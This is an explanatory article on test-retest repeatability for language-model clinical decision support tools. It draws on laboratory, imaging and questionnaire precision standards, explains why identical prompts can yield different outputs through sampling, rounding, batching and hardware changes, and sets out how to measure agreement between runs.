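# Test-retest repeatability requirements for generative AI in clinical decision support

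## What repeatability means and where medicine already requires it

Test-retest repeatability is the extent to which a tool gives the same result when applied twice to the same thing under the same conditions. Laboratories, imaging departments and designers of patient questionnaires have checked it for decades. Developers of medical software rarely had to, because most of their products followed fixed rules, which return the same output for the same input. Tools built on large language models may return different outputs for the same input.

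In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old man with high blood pressure has had two spells of weakness in his left hand since yesterday, each gone within ten minutes. A nurse types this into a triage tool built on a language model, and the tool recommends going to an emergency department today. A minute later, a second nurse who has not seen that answer enters the identical text, and the tool recommends seeing the family doctor within the week. Short spells like these can be warning signs of a stroke, so the second recommendation is dangerous, but neither nurse can tell from a single answer that the tool could also have given the other.

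A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability distribution for the next token from the instructions, the case description and the text it has already produced. Software then picks a token from that distribution, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The output can therefore differ even when the prompt, the model and its settings are the same (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*).

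Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients case-specific information or advice on diagnosis, triage, tests or treatment. A familiar older example is the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. LLM-based tools accept a description in ordinary prose and return prose, such as a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a suggested next test or a draft reply to a patient's message. Shyr and colleagues observe that most earlier studies of such tools measured how often the diagnosis was right and largely did not examine its consistency. They also concede that doctors disagree with one another, but respond that a doctor can explain the disagreement. However, an LLM can produce an explanation too, and an explanation of one answer doesn't show how often the same tool would give a different answer to the same case.

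### Four properties that come apart

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a settled vocabulary for repeatability, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM). The umbrella term is precision, which means how closely repeated measurements agree under stated conditions. Those conditions determine which type of precision is being measured.

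Repeated measurements meet JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* when they use the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, and are made within a short time. For an LLM tool, that means the same case text, prompt, model version and settings. A run is one execution of the tool on one case, from input to final output, and repeatability is the agreement between runs under those conditions.

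Reproducibility is the agreement between results on the same case when someone deliberately changes stated conditions, such as the user, site, prompt or software version. JCGM's definition includes a note, important for software, that a specification should list which conditions changed and which did not. Without that list, "reproducible" has no definite meaning. For the statistical terms, JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* refers readers to ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods. Intermediate precision lies between repeatability and reproducibility. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes it as the same procedure at the same location over a long period, while calibrations, operators or instruments may change. A hospital that uses one LLM tool for six months is working under these intermediate conditions.

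Shyr and colleagues applied the two main terms to LLMs almost unchanged, taking their wording from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They measured repeatability by running the same model, prompt and settings many times on one case, and reproducibility by switching among five prompts, each eliciting a different style of diagnostic reasoning.

LLMs make it necessary to add robustness to this core vocabulary. Robustness is the stability of the output when someone changes the input in ways that should not matter clinically, such as listing the medicines before the symptoms. Laboratories never faced quite this problem because their samples have no wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites work in which models' moral judgments shifted markedly when the label "Case 1" was changed to "(A)".

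Accuracy is agreement with the correct answer. *Evaluating Assay Precision* (Chesher, 2008) states that precision concerns only random error and has no relation to trueness. The table applies all four terms to the man with the weak hand, assuming that emergency care today is the correct advice.

| What the tool returns | Repeatable | Reproducible | Robust | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor on every run, at both hospitals, for either wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
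| Emergency care on every run at hospital A; family doctor on every run at hospital B, which wrote its own prompt | Yes | No | Yes | Only at A |
| Emergency care on every run of the original note; family doctor on every run once the medicines come first | Yes | Yes | No | Only for the original note |
| Emergency care on eight runs in ten and family doctor on two, at both hospitals, for either wording | No | No | No | On 80% of runs |

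The bottom row fails three tests at once, and the failures are connected. *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers* (Ye, Lim and Huang, 2022) models the total variance under changed conditions as a sum that includes the repeatability variance. A tool whose runs disagree under identical conditions therefore cannot agree any better across hospitals. This makes repeatability the natural property to check first, and a poor result makes the other checks hard to interpret.

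Two tools can have the same average accuracy but differ in repeatability. Suppose each scores 80 out of 100 on a test set. One fails the same 20 cases on every run, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing each case on each run. A single run would not distinguish them, yet they need different precautions. Asking again would expose many of the second tool's errors but none of the first's. Clinicians could learn which kinds of case the first tool gets wrong, whereas the second tool's errors follow no pattern.

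There is some evidence that repeatability and reproducibility are distinct from accuracy in practice as well as by definition. Shyr and colleagues gave three LLMs 518 questions from the US medical licensing examination and 90 rare disease cases, running every combination of case, prompt and model 100 times, for a total of 912,000 outputs. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had the least variation in meaning between prompts. The models were modest even when the study appeared, so their scores are a poor guide to current products, but the study weakens the case for treating high accuracy as a sign of stable answers.

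### Laboratory tests

Clinical laboratories have the most developed version of the experiment. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes the guideline that manufacturers follow, known by its code EP05. The third edition, CLSI's *Evaluation of Precision of Quantitative Measurement Procedures* (2014), keeps a design familiar from earlier versions: measure a sample on 20 days, with two runs a day and two replicates in each run. That makes 80 results per sample. (A laboratory "run" is a batch of samples that the analyser processes together, which is a different thing from a run of an LLM.)

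Chesher describes the previous edition's working rules. The laboratory tests at least two concentrations, because precision can differ along an assay's range. It separates the runs by at least two hours, changes the order of the samples, and includes at least ten patient samples in every run so that the analyser operates as it normally would.

The layout exists to pull apart sources of variation that a single pile of 80 results would mix together. Two replicates in the same run differ only through repeatability error. Two runs on one day differ by that amount plus whatever shifted between them. Results from different days also contain slower influences, such as a change of operator. The variances add:

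$$s^2_{\text{within-laboratory}} = s^2_{\text{repeatability}} + s^2_{\text{between runs}} + s^2_{\text{between days}}$$

Chesher rejects the far quicker option of measuring one sample 20 times in a morning, calling it the trivial approach, because conditions that morning may not be typical and the result tends to make the method look steadier than it is.

A worked example in the same article uses a shorter protocol, with three replicates on each of five days, which a hospital laboratory can use to check a manufacturer's claim. The 15 calcium results average 1.984 mmol/L, with a standard deviation of 0.023 mmol/L within a day and 0.026 mmol/L when day-to-day variation is included. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 1.2% within a day and 1.3% overall. Laboratories can use it to compare assays that report in different units.

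Chesher then supposes that the manufacturer had claimed a repeatability of 0.022. The observed 0.023 is worse, but a small experiment estimates a standard deviation only roughly, so the laboratory rejects the claim only if its own figure exceeds a limit that allows for chance. With ten degrees of freedom the limit is

$$0.022 \times \sqrt{20.48/10} \approx 0.031$$

and the claim stands. An observed figure 40% above the claim would have passed as well. Anyone who plans to check an LLM tool with a handful of repeats should keep that margin in mind.

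The 2014 edition added a second standard experiment to measure variation between laboratories, with three sites, five days and five replicates a day. The FDA has recognised that edition as a standard that manufacturers can use to satisfy a regulatory requirement, so it is the closest to a legal obligation of the three precedents.

The current edition, CLSI's *Evaluation of Precision of Quantitative Measurement Procedures* (2025), states that the method assumes a stable process during data collection and random, independent and normally distributed variation from each source. It does not cover tests that return only a yes or a no, and a triage recommendation is much closer to that kind of result than to a calcium concentration. CLSI directs developers of yes-or-no tests to a separate guideline, EP12.

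### Imaging measurements

Radiologists increasingly use scans to take measurements, such as the fat content of a liver or the rate at which water diffuses through a tumour. To test how repeatable a measurement is, researchers scan the same people twice over a period too short for the underlying biology to change, sometimes with only a short break between scans. Ye and colleagues note that two scans per person is the usual limit because scans are expensive, and that some contrast agents need about a day to wash out before the second scan.

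The basic statistic is the within-subject standard deviation, wSD. For $n$ people with $m$ scans each, where $Y_{ik}$ is the result of scan $k$ on person $i$ and $\bar{Y}_i$ is that person's average,

$$\text{wSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(Y_{ik}-\bar{Y}_i\right)^2}$$

With two scans for each of $n$ people, one can calculate the within-subject standard deviation by hand, by squaring the difference between each person's two measurements, adding up the squares, dividing by $2n$ and taking the square root.

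A clinician needs the answer in another form. If a patient's value was 100 in March and is 110 in June, has anything happened? Both results carry error. The variance of a difference between two independent measurements is twice the variance of one, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times wSD, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Multiplying these together gives the repeatability coefficient:

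$$\text{RC} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{wSD} \approx 2.77 \times \text{wSD}$$

For a within-subject standard deviation of 5 units, the repeatability coefficient is 1.96 × √2 × 5, or about 13.9 units. If a patient's condition has not changed, 95% of repeat measurements will differ from the first by less than that. The rise from 100 to 110 may therefore be noise, but a rise to 120 would probably reflect a real change.

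The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), set up by the Radiological Society of North America, turned this arithmetic into common practice. According to *Delivering a Quantitative Imaging Agenda* (2023), its committees write "Profiles" that standardise every step of producing a measurement so that it meets a stated performance claim. By then the society was turning the alliance into a Quantitative Imaging Committee. Following a Profile is voluntary, but researchers do apply the rule. In early trials of a cancer drug, *Magnetic resonance imaging of tumor response to stroma-modifying pegvorhyaluronidase alpha (PEGPH20) therapy* (2024) counted a change in a tumour as significant only when the increase or decrease exceeded the repeatability coefficient.

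Repeatability coefficients measured in patients can be large and uncertain. *Multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging for radiotherapy response evaluation* (2025), a pilot study of soft tissue sarcoma, scanned 13 patients twice before treatment. For T2, a magnetic relaxation time, the within-subject standard deviation was 4.8 milliseconds and the coefficient was 13.3 milliseconds, close to the worked example above. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation ran from 3.0 to 6.7, so the true coefficient could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 19. For K-trans, a measure of how quickly contrast agent leaks out of blood vessels, the coefficient was 65% of the value itself, so a radiologist would have no good ground for calling a 50% fall in a tumour's K-trans a response to treatment.

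The K-trans figure is a percentage because the measurement error grew with the measured value. In such cases, Ye and colleagues recommend the within-subject coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of a person's repeated measurements as a fraction of their mean.

A measurement can reveal differences between groups and still be too noisy to guide the care of one patient. *Test-retest reliability of myelin imaging in the human spinal cord* (2018) found statistically significant group differences that were no larger than the error between repeat scans. Averaging over many people reduces this noise, but a clinician with one patient cannot do that. The evidence of repeatability required also depends on the measurement's purpose. *Imaging biomarker roadmap for cancer studies* (2016) accepts single-centre repeatability for monitoring patients in an early trial at that centre, but calls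 for evidence from several centres, both expert and non-expert, before a biomarker is used for screening or diagnosis across whole populations.

### Questionnaires

Psychologists and health researchers call the corresponding property test-retest reliability. They measure it by giving the same questionnaire twice to people whose condition has not changed. The interval is hard to choose because people remember and repeat their earlier answers if it is too short, and some of them get better or worse if it is too long. *Statistical validity and reliability of the Persian version* (2020), which concerns a questionnaire for patients with knee meniscus injuries, used an interval of seven days and a sample of 50 patients.

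The usual summary is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

A value near 1 means that measurement error contributes almost nothing to the spread of scores. Researchers convert the ICC back into the units of the questionnaire through the standard error of measurement (SEM), and from there into the smallest detectable change (SDC):

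$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1-\text{ICC}}, \qquad \text{SDC} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM}$$

SD is the standard deviation of all the scores. Rearranging the definition of the ICC shows that, in this simple model, the standard error of measurement equals what radiologists call the within-subject standard deviation, and the smallest detectable change equals their repeatability coefficient.

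The ICC depends on who took part. If the measurement error stays at 5 units, a questionnaire has an ICC of 1 − 25/225, or 0.89, in a varied group whose scores have a standard deviation of 15. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 8, the same questionnaire has an ICC of 1 − 25/64, or 0.61. The questionnaire is equally noisy in both groups, and its smallest detectable change is still 13.9 units. Ye and colleagues therefore insist that the participants represent the population in which clinicians will use the measurement.

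In *The Need for Device-Specific Training Before Handheld Ultrasound Use* (2026), sonography students repeatedly measured the width of two artificial aortic aneurysms. On conventional equipment, a student's own readings varied by nearly the same amount for both objects, with standard deviations of 0.162 and 0.149 cm, but the ICC was 0.44 for the first and 0.79 for the second. The ICC was higher for the second because the students differed from one another much more when measuring it, even though those differences were errors, since every student was measuring the same object. The repeatability coefficients, 0.45 and 0.41 cm, more accurately reflect how consistent each student's readings were.

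COSMIN, an international initiative on the quality of health measurement instruments, sets thresholds for these statistics. Under the *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (2024), test-retest reliability is sufficient when the ICC, or an equivalent coefficient for categorical data, is at least 0.70. Measurement error is sufficient when the smallest detectable change is below the minimal important change, which is the smallest difference that matters to patients. If no one has established the minimal important change, measurement error is rated indeterminate, however small the error.

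The second criterion is better for clinical purposes, as a short calculation shows. With an ICC of 0.70, the smallest detectable change is 2.77 × √0.30, or about 1.5 standard deviations of the whole group's scores. A patient would have to move from the middle of the range to near its edge before a clinician could be confident that the change was real. That is tolerable for comparing the averages of two large groups but close to useless for managing one person. Some reviewers therefore set a higher bar. *Measurement Properties of Hand‐Held Dynamometry for Ankle Strength Assessment* (2026) required 0.70 for use with groups but 0.90 for decisions about individuals, which are the decisions that clinical decision support informs. At 0.90 the smallest detectable change drops to about 0.9 standard deviations, which is still not small.

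### What carries over to a language model

The same basic method works for LLMs, which is to hold the input fixed, repeat the test, and compare the results. In one respect, LLMs are easier to test than anything above, because a written case does not get better or worse between runs. It serves the same purpose as the phantoms that radiologists scan in place of patients. Tests are also easier to repeat with LLMs. Imaging researchers can usually get only two scans per person, while Shyr and colleagues ran each case 100 times.

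The advice to spread measurements over time also applies to generative AI. A hundred runs within one minute, like Chesher's single morning, sample only the conditions at that time, and the company that operates the model may change something the following week. COSMIN's second criterion applies as well, because whether a tool is repeatable enough depends on how large a difference would alter a patient's care, which cannot be determined from a coefficient.

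Memory and practice effects are mostly absent when an LLM is retested, because a fresh session retains nothing from the previous run. Testers therefore need no seven-day gap between runs. However, some products store earlier conversations, and some read the patient's record, which may now contain the tool's own previous advice. In either case, the second run has different input from the first.

Lin applies psychometric terms to LLMs. Test-retest consistency becomes agreement across repeated administrations, and parallel-forms reliability, which psychologists check with two equivalent versions of a test, becomes agreement across prompts that mean the same thing. Lin also lists problems the classical theory does not cover, including sensitivity to the prompt, observations that are not independent, and the lack of stable traits in the respondent. The lack of independence is the easiest to overlook.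 One hundred runs on one case provide a lot of information about that case but very little about the next patient, so an analyst who treats them as 100 independent observations will report far more certainty than the data support.

The output is the hardest part to transfer. If a tool returns a number, such as a percentage risk of stroke, the formulas above apply unchanged, and a within-case standard deviation of 5 percentage points means that two runs could differ by 13. Most LLM tools return paragraphs, which have no standard deviation, so researchers must first decide what counts as the same answer, then use agreement statistics for categories or measures of textual similarity.

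An LLM's errors may follow a different pattern from an analyser's, even when its advice reduces to a few categories. Repeated calcium assay results scatter around their mean, and large errors are predictably rare. Given the same description of a man with a possible stroke 100 times, an LLM might recommend emergency care 97 times and the family doctor three times, with nothing in between. The laboratory protocol that Chesher describes requires laboratories to reject any pair of replicates that differ by more than 5.5 standard deviations, find and fix the cause, and repeat the run. This rule is sensible when the cause is a blocked pipette, but applied to the LLM it would delete the three runs that sent the man home to wait for an appointment.

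## Why the same prompt can produce different answers

An answer that appears three times in 100 runs could arise at any of several steps between the nurse's request about the man with the weak hand and the finished advice. The product first adds its own instructions to her text, and sometimes earlier messages, parts of the patient's record or documents from a search. A server converts all of this into tokens and processes it together with other users' requests. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token. This pick is the only step that developers deliberately randomise, and it usually causes most of the variation.

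### Picking the next token

The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities. For token $i$ with logit $y_i$, in a vocabulary of $N$ tokens,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature stretches the gaps between logits, so the leading token takes more of the probability. A high temperature evens the probabilities out.

Suppose the triage tool has written "The most likely cause is a" and the next token can only be "transient", "trapped" or "migraine". "Transient" would begin "transient ischaemic attack", a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke, and "trapped" would begin "trapped nerve". If the three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, the probability of "transient" at temperature 1 is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or 7.39/11.11.

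| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1.0 | Probability at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| transient | 2 | 66.5% | 96.4% |
| trapped | 1 | 24.5% | 3.4% |
| migraine | 0 | 9.0% | 0.1% |

At temperature 1, about one run in four blames a trapped nerve. At 0.3, about one run in 29 does.

Many tools also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9 and temperature at 1, "transient" and "trapped" are kept because together they reach 91%, and their probabilities rescale to 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.3, "transient" exceeds 90% alone, so it is the only token that can be drawn.

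Temperature never changes which token is most likely. If the model had given "trapped" the highest logit, a low temperature would have made the tool wrong on nearly every run. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a test that put 91 questions on children's hormone disorders to each model ten times. At temperature 0.3, Diabetica-7B chose the same option on all ten runs for 29 questions, and 16 of those answers were wrong. At temperature 1.0, it did so for only ten questions, and seven of those answers were wrong.

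The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Reusing the seed should therefore repeat the draws, but only if the probabilities are also identical. When a random number falls near the border between two tokens, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change which token it selects.

### How one token redirects a diagnosis

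Once a model has written "trapped", "nerve" will almost certainly follow, and the next sentences will probably explain why a trapped nerve fits the symptoms and why the family doctor can deal with it. The model may write a correction later, but it does not normally delete words it has already written.

The first word that differs between two runs need not be medical. D'Amario and colleagues show two outputs generated from the same model and prompt, with sampling switched off, using two different functions of one software library. Both outputs begin with the same paragraph about a child's eye problems. They first differ in the second paragraph, where one goes straight on to the child's unusual head shape and the other adds "There's more than just the eyes" before doing so. The diagnosis in the first output is hypochondroplasia, an inherited disorder of bone growth, while in the second it is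 severe vitamin D deficiency, which doctors treat with supplements. The added sentence may not have caused the second diagnosis, since small numerical differences could have kept accumulating after it.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. This selection step involves no randomness, so many developers assume that the tool is repeatable.

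In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested whether models repeat their answers when the temperature is set to 0 and the seed is fixed. They ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks. On some tasks, the best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points above the worst. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer on all ten runs for 99.6% of navigation puzzles but for only half of the college mathematics questions. It did not produce ten identical texts for any of the mathematics questions.

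The models Atil and colleagues tested are now old. Because other companies hosted them, the team could only guess why their output varied. When the team ran Llama-3-8B on its own processors without the usual speed optimisations, the output never varied, which narrowed down the cause.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format in common use for LLMs:

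$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 \rightarrow 1.0078 \qquad\qquad (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1.0$$

Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. The two small numbers sum to 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding their sum to 1.0 rounds up. Adding them one at a time leaves the total at 1.0, because each is less than half the gap.

Such differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues compared two runs of a model on different hardware set-ups. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced a similar split to the 280th step of an answer, where one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5. That change, the smallest BF16 can express for a number of that size, reversed the order of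 the top two tokens.

The order of additions changes on shared servers because they process several users' requests together in a batch to keep expensive graphics processors (GPUs) busy. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the serving software chooses its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, partly by the number of tokens in the batch. Two kernels can compute the same sum and round it differently. The rounding in the second nurse's request may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

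That is only 2.5% of answers, but the wording varies much more. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab collected 1,000 greedy outputs from Qwen3-235B for the same input. The outputs included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on three clinical prompts at temperature 0, with and without a fixed seed, and ran each of the 12 combinations 20 times. When the local server handled one request at a time, every combination produced 20 identical texts. When other requests shared the batches, four of the 12 produced two or three different texts, and fixing the seed did not prevent this. The differences were mild. In the triage example, all three versions recommended the same urgent action but differed on which type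 of shock the patient was in. At a temperature above 0, the same open-ended prompts produced between 14 and 20 different texts in 20 runs, so for short answers batching matters far less than temperature.

Longer answers are more likely to diverge, because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie to flip. If the chance were one in 10,000 per token, two runs of a 200-token reply would diverge about 2% of the time, and two runs of a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would diverge 63% of the time. Yuan and colleagues tested a reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. More than 90% of the problems produced diverging texts in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so few suppliers would choose it for a busy service.

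### New machine, different answers

A change of hardware or system software can have the same effect as a change of batch, and average accuracy may not reveal it. D'Amario and colleagues reran four of their medical models on a second computer with the same model files, prompt and main software library, and with sampling off. The first computer used version 11.8 of CUDA, the software layer that lets programs run on NVIDIA's GPUs, and the second used version 12.8. Accuracy changed by one to four percentage points, which is well within chance. But the models chose the same option on both computers for only 45% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model.

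HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the most accurate of the four models, changed its answer on about 36 of the 91 questions, but its total of correct answers changed by only four. Changes from wrong to right largely offset changes from right to wrong, and some changes must have been from one wrong option to another.

D'Amario and colleagues attribute the shift to the CUDA versions, but the GPU also changed, from an L40S to an RTX 5090, so the experiment cannot separate the two. The models were also weak, answering about a third of the questions correctly when guessing among five options would get a fifth. A model this close to guessing will have many near-ties for rounding to break, so a stronger model would probably change fewer answers. Even so, a hospital would have no warning of such a change, because the model's name and version would stay the same after a server upgrade and a check of average accuracy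 would pass.

### The price of repeatable arithmetic

Engineers can stop other users' requests from affecting an answer by making the computation batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. Engineers usually achieve this by fixing how the kernel splits up each sum, even when a different split would be faster for the current load.

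*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reported a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines Lab's original version of deterministic inference and about 34% for a new deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program. Over 50 trials, ordinary serving produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the new mode produced one. The new mode also accepted a seed for each request, which made sampling above temperature 0 repeatable too. Still, LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

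On a shared server, one request for deterministic output can slow down the others. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request cut the throughput of an 11-request batch by 56%. Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over several GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, had 1.6 to 10.3 times the normal delay per token.

By November 2026, lost speed was no longer a convincing objection to making outputs repeatable, at least in research systems. Xin and colleagues' method, which keeps the fast kernels but fixes the choice between them, took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard serving. Qi and colleagues instead fixed the shape of the batch and lost less than 1% in speed compared with ordinary batching, though their guarantee holds only for one batch size on one hardware and software set-up. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation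 of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), batch-invariant kernels remove variation within one type of GPU, but their results still differ between types.

Support for repeatable output is better for those who run their own servers than for customers of a hosted model. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page still labels the feature as beta, but it lists dozens of tested open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. A customer of a closed model cannot switch the feature on and has to rely on what the supplier promises, which may be very little for seeds. *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a supplier whose documentation offered only "best-effort determinism", though this is weak evidence for the market as a whole.

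Some suppliers have also removed the temperature setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI reasoning model that now has newer successors, does not let users set it. At least one major model therefore cannot meet a protocol that requires temperature 0, and developers need to check each newer model's documentation for both temperature and seed settings.

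### Variation outside the model

Two identical notes can also reach the model inside different prompts. Many clinical tools search a library of guidelines and paste the best matches in front of the case. If someone adds a document to the library, the matches may change. If the model writes the search query itself, one different word in the query can bring back different guidelines, so the answer is based on different evidence. The tool may also insert today's date or the patient's latest results.

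When a tool works in several steps, its answers have more chances to differ. An agent (an LLM that can call other software) might look up a potassium result on one run and the medication list on the next, and everything it writes afterwards depends on what it retrieved. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that in their hospital-record tasks, most of the runs that diverged had done so by the agent's second step. Repeating a question in the same chat also changes the prompt, because the prompt now includes the first answer.

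If a tool's search returns different guidelines from an unchanged library, the difference counts against the tool's repeatability because the search is part of the run. If the library has changed, the test conditions have changed too, so the comparison measures reproducibility instead.

Suppliers can also replace the model without telling anyone. Lin lists silent updates among the reasons researchers cannot repeat LLM experiments, and asks them to record the supplier, model, version, query date and settings for every study. A pinned version, a named release that the supplier promises not to change, protects against this for as long as the supplier offers it.

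### What each control removes

No single setting deals with all of these sources.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | The random draw | Rounding differences that flip near-ties; some models do not offer the setting |
| Fixed seed | Differences between random draws, if the probabilities are identical | Rounding differences; a change in the prompt can still change the answer |
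| Batch-invariant computation | The effect of other users' requests on rounding | Sampling, unless the seed is also fixed; differences between GPU types |
| Local hosting | Strangers' traffic and the supplier's unannounced changes | Sampling; batching among the hospital's own users; the effects of its own upgrades |
| Caching of answers | All differences between exactly identical requests while the stored answer lasts | The chance element in the first answer; a fresh run when the text changes |
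| Pinned version | Changes to the model itself | Sampling and batching; changes to hardware, system software and document libraries |

A tool should be fully repeatable, giving the same text every time for the same complete prompt, if it runs at temperature 0 with batch-invariant computation, a pinned version, and unchanged hardware and software. It may still lack robustness, because near-ties between possible answers remain. If a model rates emergency care only slightly above a visit to the family doctor, writing "left-hand weakness" instead of "weakness in his left hand" may be enough to reverse its advice.

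An answer cache can make a tool look more repeatable than it is, because it stores the first reply to a request and returns it whenever the identical request comes in. Prefix caching stores intermediate calculations instead, so the model still writes a new answer, and Xin and colleagues list it among the things that can alter rounding. With an answer cache switched on, 100 runs produce one answer and 99 copies of it, so agreement would be 100% even for a tool that sends the man to the emergency department on eight fresh runs in ten and to his family doctor on the other two. A fixed seed can also hide variation because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, it turns five runs into one draw repeated. To measure how much the tool varies, a tester has to switch off the answer cache and let the seed change between runs.

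## How agreement between runs is measured

A tester might enter the same note about a man with a weak hand ten times, with the answer cache off and the random seed allowed to vary. Before counting disagreements among the ten answers, the tester has to decide what counts as the same answer. Two answers can match in their exact text, their meaning, their category (such as the diagnosis or triage level) or the clinical action they recommend, and they may match in one of these ways but not another.

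Two runs on the same patient might end, "This is probably a transient ischaemic attack. Go to the emergency department today," and "A trapped nerve is more likely, but go to the emergency department today to rule out a stroke." The texts and the leading diagnoses differ, but the recommended action is the same. Two runs on another patient might recommend "aspirin 75 mg once daily" and "aspirin 300 mg once daily". These texts are nearly identical, but the second dose is four times the first.

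The rule for deciding whether outputs match can change a result from near-total agreement to none. Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times at temperature 0 on multiple-choice questions about humorous edits of band and film names. It chose the same option on all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but it did not produce ten identical texts for any of them. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a smaller gap in data-processing tasks, also at temperature 0, where 1% to 7% of outputs differed as text but under 1% differed when an LLM judged whether they were equivalent.

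For clinical decision support, the action is usually the most important thing to compare, because it determines what happens to the patient. Exact text still matters when another program reads the output. Atil and colleagues point out that a formatting change that a person would ignore can break that program.

### Counting disagreements

Once every output has a category, the rest is counting. If $n_j$ of a case's $k$ runs fall in category $j$, the share of pairs of runs that agree is

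$$P = \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

Pairwise disagreement for a case is $1-P$, where $P$ is the share of pairs of runs that agree, and the reported figure is the average over all cases. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if eight runs send a patient to the emergency department and two send him to his family doctor, 8 × 2 = 16 pairs disagree, or 36%.

The any-disagreement rate is the share of cases on which at least one run differs from the others. An eight-to-two split, a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split each count as one inconsistent case. "Percent agreement" can mean either the average of $P$ or the share of cases on which all runs agree, so the figure is of little use unless the study defines the term.

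The any-disagreement rate also depends on how many times the tester ran each case. Suppose a tool chooses between "admit" and "send home", and for a certain patient it returns "admit" with probability 0.9. Two runs differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, however many runs the tester makes. The chance that at least one of $k$ runs differs is

$$1 - 0.9^k - 0.1^k$$

which keeps growing with $k$. The table gives the results for tool A, which behaves this way on every case, and for tool B, which gives a fixed answer on 64% of cases and in effect tosses a coin on the other 36%.

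| Runs per case | Pairwise disagreement, both tools | Any-disagreement rate, tool A | Any-disagreement rate, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

Two studies of the same tool could report that 27% of cases were inconsistent over three runs and 65% over ten. When only two answers are possible, readers can convert a three-run rate to pairwise disagreement, because the three-run rate is always 1.5 times as high. There is no general conversion for more than three runs, as tools A and B show, so other researchers can compare their results with a study's only if it publishes the counts for each case.

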